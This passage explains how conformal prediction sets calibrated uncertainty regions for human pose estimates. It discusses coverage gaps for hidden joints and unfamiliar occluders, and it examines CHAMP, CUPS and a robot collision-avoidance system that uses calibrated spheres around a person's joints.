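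Conformal calibration works for any network and doesn't assume that errors are Gaussian. An inaccurate network gets a large sphere. To make the sphere's size depend on the image, researchers can divide each held-out error by the network's predicted σ before sorting. If the 90th smallest ratio is 2.5, a wrist with a σ of 20 mm gets a radius of 50 mm, and one with a σ of 100 mm gets 250 mm. In the earlier example of five wrists, the network ranked its errors perfectly, but each σ was only a quarter of the error. Calibrating on similar wrists would give a ratio of 4 and correct the radii.

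The region can also come from several sampled poses. The score is then the distance from the true wrist to the nearest sample, and the region is made up of small spheres, one around each sample. If a forearm could point towards or away from the camera, good samples produce two groups of small spheres instead of one large sphere centred on the empty space between them.

All of this depends on the calibration and test cases being exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together does not change their joint probability distribution. Independent photographs from one population are exchangeable. But 99 consecutive frames of one man at a desk contain little more information than a single frame, and almost none about a woman playing tennis.

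### Good average coverage, poor coverage of hidden joints

Even when the data are exchangeable, the guarantee holds only on average over all cases. As in the earlier example of visible and hidden joints, good coverage of one group can mask poor coverage of the other. If coverage is 97% on the 80% of joints that are visible and 62% on the rest, it still averages 90%. This can easily happen with a fixed radius, which is too large for a wrist in plain view and too small for one under a table. Dividing the errors by the predicted σ helps only if σ grows as much as the errors do.

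*Adaptive Geodesic Conformal Prediction for Egocentric Camera Pose Estimation* (2026) found a similar gap when predicting the future position and orientation of a body-worn camera. With a single threshold for all cases, overall coverage was about 91%, against a target of 90%. In Q4, a group of difficult cases, coverage ranged from 25% to 85% and fell short of the target in all 108 combinations of participant, predictor and time horizon.

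In *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* (2023), Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues proved that conformal prediction keeps its average coverage with almost any method of filling in missing values. But they found that its intervals tend to be too narrow for some patterns of missing values. A hidden wrist is a similar missing input, because its position can only partly be inferred from the rest of the body.

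### Calibration by visibility

One remedy is to calibrate each group separately, as Mondrian conformal prediction does. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the general procedure, which guarantees that coverage reaches the target within every group. With 99 held-out errors per group, the 90th smallest might be 60 mm for visible wrists and 260 mm for hidden ones. Spheres with these radii have at least 90% coverage in each group, and the larger spheres show the user how little the image reveals about hidden wrists.

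In practice, a program has to decide which wrists are hidden. If the same detector does this during calibration and in use, the guarantee applies to the wrists it labels as hidden, including visible ones it mislabels. Suppose it labels 100 wrists as visible but 5 of them are behind a bag. The 60 mm regions could miss all 5 and still cover at least 90% of the 100. Confidence is a poor substitute for a visibility label, because Gu and colleagues found that joints with low confidence are not necessarily invisible.

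Calibration also becomes harder as the groups become more specific. A hidden wrist is easier to locate when the elbow is visible, so hidden wrists might need separate groups for visible and hidden elbows. But a skeleton with 17 joints has 131,072 possible combinations of visible and hidden joints, and no dataset has enough examples of each. *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Missing Covariates* (2024) shows that there are theoretical limits to guaranteeing coverage for every pattern of missing data without further assumptions.

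Zaffran and colleagues reduce the need for data by hiding values in complete calibration examples to match the test case's pattern of missing values. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) adapts this principle to classifiers that may lose an entire sensor. For body pose, researchers could cover the wrists in photographs where they know the wrists' true positions.

Basing uncertainty regions on errors from artificially covered wrists works less well if the reason a wrist is hidden also affects where it is. A wrist that a researcher covers with a grey square was originally in view, perhaps on a table. Wrists hidden in ordinary photographs are more often under the table, in a pocket or behind someone's back. The errors on the covered wrists could therefore be smaller than those on naturally hidden ones, which would make the regions too small.

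### Occluders that the calibration data lack

Calibrating visible and hidden joints separately does not correct for unfamiliar occluders. Suppose a system's calibration photographs show people behind desks, where hidden hands usually rest on the thighs. A hospital then uses the system to monitor patients in bed, whose hands lie under a blanket on the chest, at the side or under the pillow. Both sets of hands count as hidden joints, but the errors are likely to be larger under the blanket. A radius that covers 90% of hands behind desks might cover only half of those in bed.

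Predicted variances may not correct this, because they can fail to rise in unfamiliar scenes, as in Kendall and Gal's indoor test. If a pose network predicts a small σ for a hand under an unfamiliar blanket, multiplying that σ by a factor fitted on desk scenes gives a region that is too small.

The most reliable solution is to collect new calibration data. The hospital would need measured hand positions for about 100 independent cases under blankets, perhaps from pressure sensors or small trackers on the wrists, but it would not have to retrain the network. Giving more weight to the calibration cases that most resemble the new ones may also help, but not if no calibration case resembles a patient in bed. A monitor for unfamiliar images can at least warn the user that the stated coverage may no longer apply.

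### CHAMP and CUPS

Two systems from 2024 applied conformal prediction to human pose. *CHAMP* (Zhang and Carlone, 2024) used it to filter the poses that a diffusion model proposes for a video. For each sequence of 2D joints, the model generates 80 candidate 3D sequences. A scoring network, trained together with the diffusion model, scores each candidate from 0 to 1 for how realistic it looks. Conformal calibration on held-out data determines the minimum score. The system discards candidates below that minimum and averages the rest, giving more weight to those with higher scores.

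On Human3.6M, filtering reduced the MPJPE from 39.2 to 36.9 mm. The true poses scored above the threshold in about 90% of cases (±5 points across activities), which matches the target. Zhang and Carlone acknowledge that video data are not fully exchangeable, but argue that using long sequences from different videos reduces the problem.

However, this coverage is less informative than a 120 mm sphere, because it means only that the true pose would have passed the realism test. The set of passing poses could be enormous, and could include both a man with his hidden hand in his pocket and the same man with that hand behind his back. The paper does not report the set's width in millimetres or its coverage for hidden joints.

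In 500 random samples, the score had a Pearson correlation of −0.41 with the pose error, a moderate link. Zhang and Carlone also report that a straight line fitted to these data explains 26% of the variation in error, but a correlation of −0.41 implies only 17%. They show a failure in which most of the proposed poses misplace the right elbow, leaving too few good poses for filtering to produce a good average.

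Zhang and Carlone (2024), in *CUPS*, extended the approach to SMPL bodies and dealt with exchangeability more directly. CUPS gives calibration examples different weights, which depend on how similar the network's internal features are for the predicted body and the true one. The table gives the coverage with a target of 90%:

| Calibration | 3DPW | MPI-INF-3DHP | Human3.6M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.0% | 83.2% | 85.2% |
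| Weighted | 86.2% | 87.3% | 89.0% |

Ordinary calibration fell short by 5 to 9 points, and weighting removed more than half of that shortfall. The shortfall is direct evidence that the exchangeability assumption can fail on standard video datasets, even without a deliberately unfamiliar occluder.

The paper also derives lower bounds of about 84 to 87% for the weighted method, but these require further assumptions about how the data change. Even under those assumptions, the bounds may not apply, because the theorem behind them requires weights chosen in advance, while CUPS calculates them from the true answers in the calibration data. As with CHAMP, the set consists of bodies that pass a learned test, so its coverage doesn't measure how far away a hidden hand might be.

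A region defined by a network's internal scores or features can also fall short of its target coverage when it is converted into real positions. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) cites a motion predictor calibrated in such an internal space with a target of 95%. Its regions contained the true poses on Human3.6M only 79.3% of the time.

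### Regions that a robot must avoid

To avoid hitting a person, a robot arm needs an estimate, in metres, of where the person could be. Thumm and colleagues calibrate the predicted positions of the person's joints directly in 3D space.

The system locates 13 joints in the images from two cameras and predicts a covariance matrix for each. It combines the two views into 3D positions, each with its own covariance matrix. A second network uses the last 50 poses, about two seconds of movement, to predict the next 10, with a covariance matrix $C$ for every joint at every step.

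Each covariance matrix describes an ellipsoid. To make collision checks fast, the system replaces it with a sphere. The calibration score is the distance between the predicted and true joint divided by the standard deviation along the ellipsoid's longest axis:

$$A = \frac{\lVert p - \hat p \rVert}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(C)}}$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}(C)$ is the largest variance in any direction. Conformal calibration finds a threshold α for each joint and time step, and the sphere has a radius of $\alpha\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(C)}$. Suppose a wrist has standard deviations of 30 mm towards the camera and 10 mm in the other two directions. With a threshold of 6, the sphere has a radius of 180 mm. It has nine times the volume of the matching ellipsoid, because it allows for a 180 mm error in every direction.

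The system then joins the spheres of neighbouring joints, such as the elbow and wrist, into a capsule and adds the thickness of the limb. Between predicted steps, it enlarges the capsule to allow for the person moving at 2 metres per second, which adds 40 mm at 20 milliseconds after a step.

Before each movement, the robot's controller calculates the space the arm would sweep through if it made the movement and then braked to a stop. If this space overlaps no capsule, the arm makes the movement. Otherwise, it follows the last path that passed the check, which ends in a stop. A larger σ for a hidden hand therefore makes the robot stop earlier or keep farther away.

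### Coverage and caution

Thumm and colleagues set the target at 99.99%. They calibrated the system on half of the recordings of one Human3.6M actor and tested it on another actor. The volumes in the table appear to be those of the spheres around single joints:

| Method | Joints outside their region | Median volume (m³) | Predictions with at least one joint outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted covariances without calibration | 0.68% | 0.011 | 18% |
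| Conformal, one threshold per joint and time step | 0.016% | 0.090 | 1.3% |
| Conformal, one threshold for everything | 0.0001% | 0.413 | 0.046% |
| Standard safety model (up to 2 m/s in any direction) | 0.0005% | 0.686 | 0.29% |

Without calibration, the miss rate was 68 times the permitted 0.01%, so the Gaussian formula can badly underestimate rare large errors. Conformal calibration reduced the miss rate by a factor of more than 40, to 0.016%, which was still above the target. That may be because the two actors move differently, or because overlapping stretches of one person's movement contain much less information than the same number of separate stretches.

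Calibration reduced misses but made the regions about eight times larger. If it were a sphere, the median region would have a radius of 28 cm, compared with 14 cm before calibration and 55 cm for the standard safety model. This is much smaller than the standard model's region, but a robot still has to assume the wrist could be anywhere in a ball more than half a metre across.

The last column matters more for safety. Each prediction contains 130 spheres (13 joints at 10 time steps), so even rare misses add up, and 1.3% of predictions had at least one joint outside its sphere. Using a single threshold for the entire prediction reduces this to 0.046% but makes the regions much larger.

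Most of these misses would not cause a collision, because the robot also has to be in the wrong place. To estimate the risk, Thumm and colleagues replayed the failed predictions in 265 billion simulated positions around a robot. Four of these positions led to a dangerous contact. From this, they calculate fewer than 0.95 dangerous failures per million hours, with 99.999% confidence. Designers of collaborative robots commonly aim for a safety level that requires fewer than one.

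The result depends on the simulated workplace, where the person is in the robot's path for only 2.3 minutes per hour. If risk grows in proportion to that time, 3 minutes per hour would raise the estimate to about 1.2 failures per million hours, above the limit. Thumm and colleagues also state that a low estimate is not enough for certification. For example, the system has no backup hardware, and certification requires protection against software faults.

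### Unfamiliar scenes in the robot system

The training gives extra weight to cases with uncertain input, such as occlusions. However, the published coverage of 99.984% combines hidden and visible joints, and Human3.6M has little occlusion by objects, so the figure is weak evidence about a worker whose arm is behind a crate. If 1% of joints were hidden and the system missed 1% of those, these misses alone would equal the entire permitted miss rate of 0.01%.

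A separate monitor checks for images and movements that differ from the training data. When it flags an image, the system ignores the detected pose and uses its earlier prediction instead. This reduced interruptions by 24% and increased the average pose error by 1.9%. But Thumm and colleagues acknowledge that the conformal guarantee does not cover these reused predictions.

The monitor also barely improved safety in the main test, removing only 2 of the 436 failed predictions. It separated normal images from photographs of tigers almost perfectly, but a tiger is much easier to recognise as unfamiliar than a familiar worker behind a new crate. A useful test would add new occluders to the scene and count both the missed joints and the warnings.

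The median processing time was 66 milliseconds on a powerful desktop computer, but the cameras delivered a new image every 40 milliseconds. A hand moving at 2 metres per second travels 13 cm in 66 milliseconds. Thumm and colleagues leave guarantees about processing time to future work.

### Evidence from devices in use

There is little published evidence from devices in everyday use. Thumm and colleagues ran their system on a real robot arm with one depth camera and report that it always stopped before the operator could reach it, but they do not give the number of trials or the measured coverage. An arm that stops too readily would also pass this test, so the result doesn't show whether the regions were the right size. The virtual-reality headset demonstration by Shukla and colleagues had no measured positions for the covered mouth.

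The clinical recordings come closest to ordinary use. Cotton and Sinz made some of them in a gym where hospital patients have therapy, and their data include people with prostheses or neurological conditions. The later comparison with a walkway adds an independent measurement of the feet. Neither study tracks over the long term how often clinicians relied on a narrow interval that turned out to be wrong, or discarded a good recording because its interval was too wide.

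Collecting such a record would not require measuring every patient or worker. A factory could install an extra camera that covers the area behind the usual obstacles but does not control the robot. Once a week, engineers could compare the recorded positions of the hidden hands with the regions that the robot had avoided. If those regions had contained only 62% of the hands, the engineers could discover this from the recordings without an accident having to reveal it.
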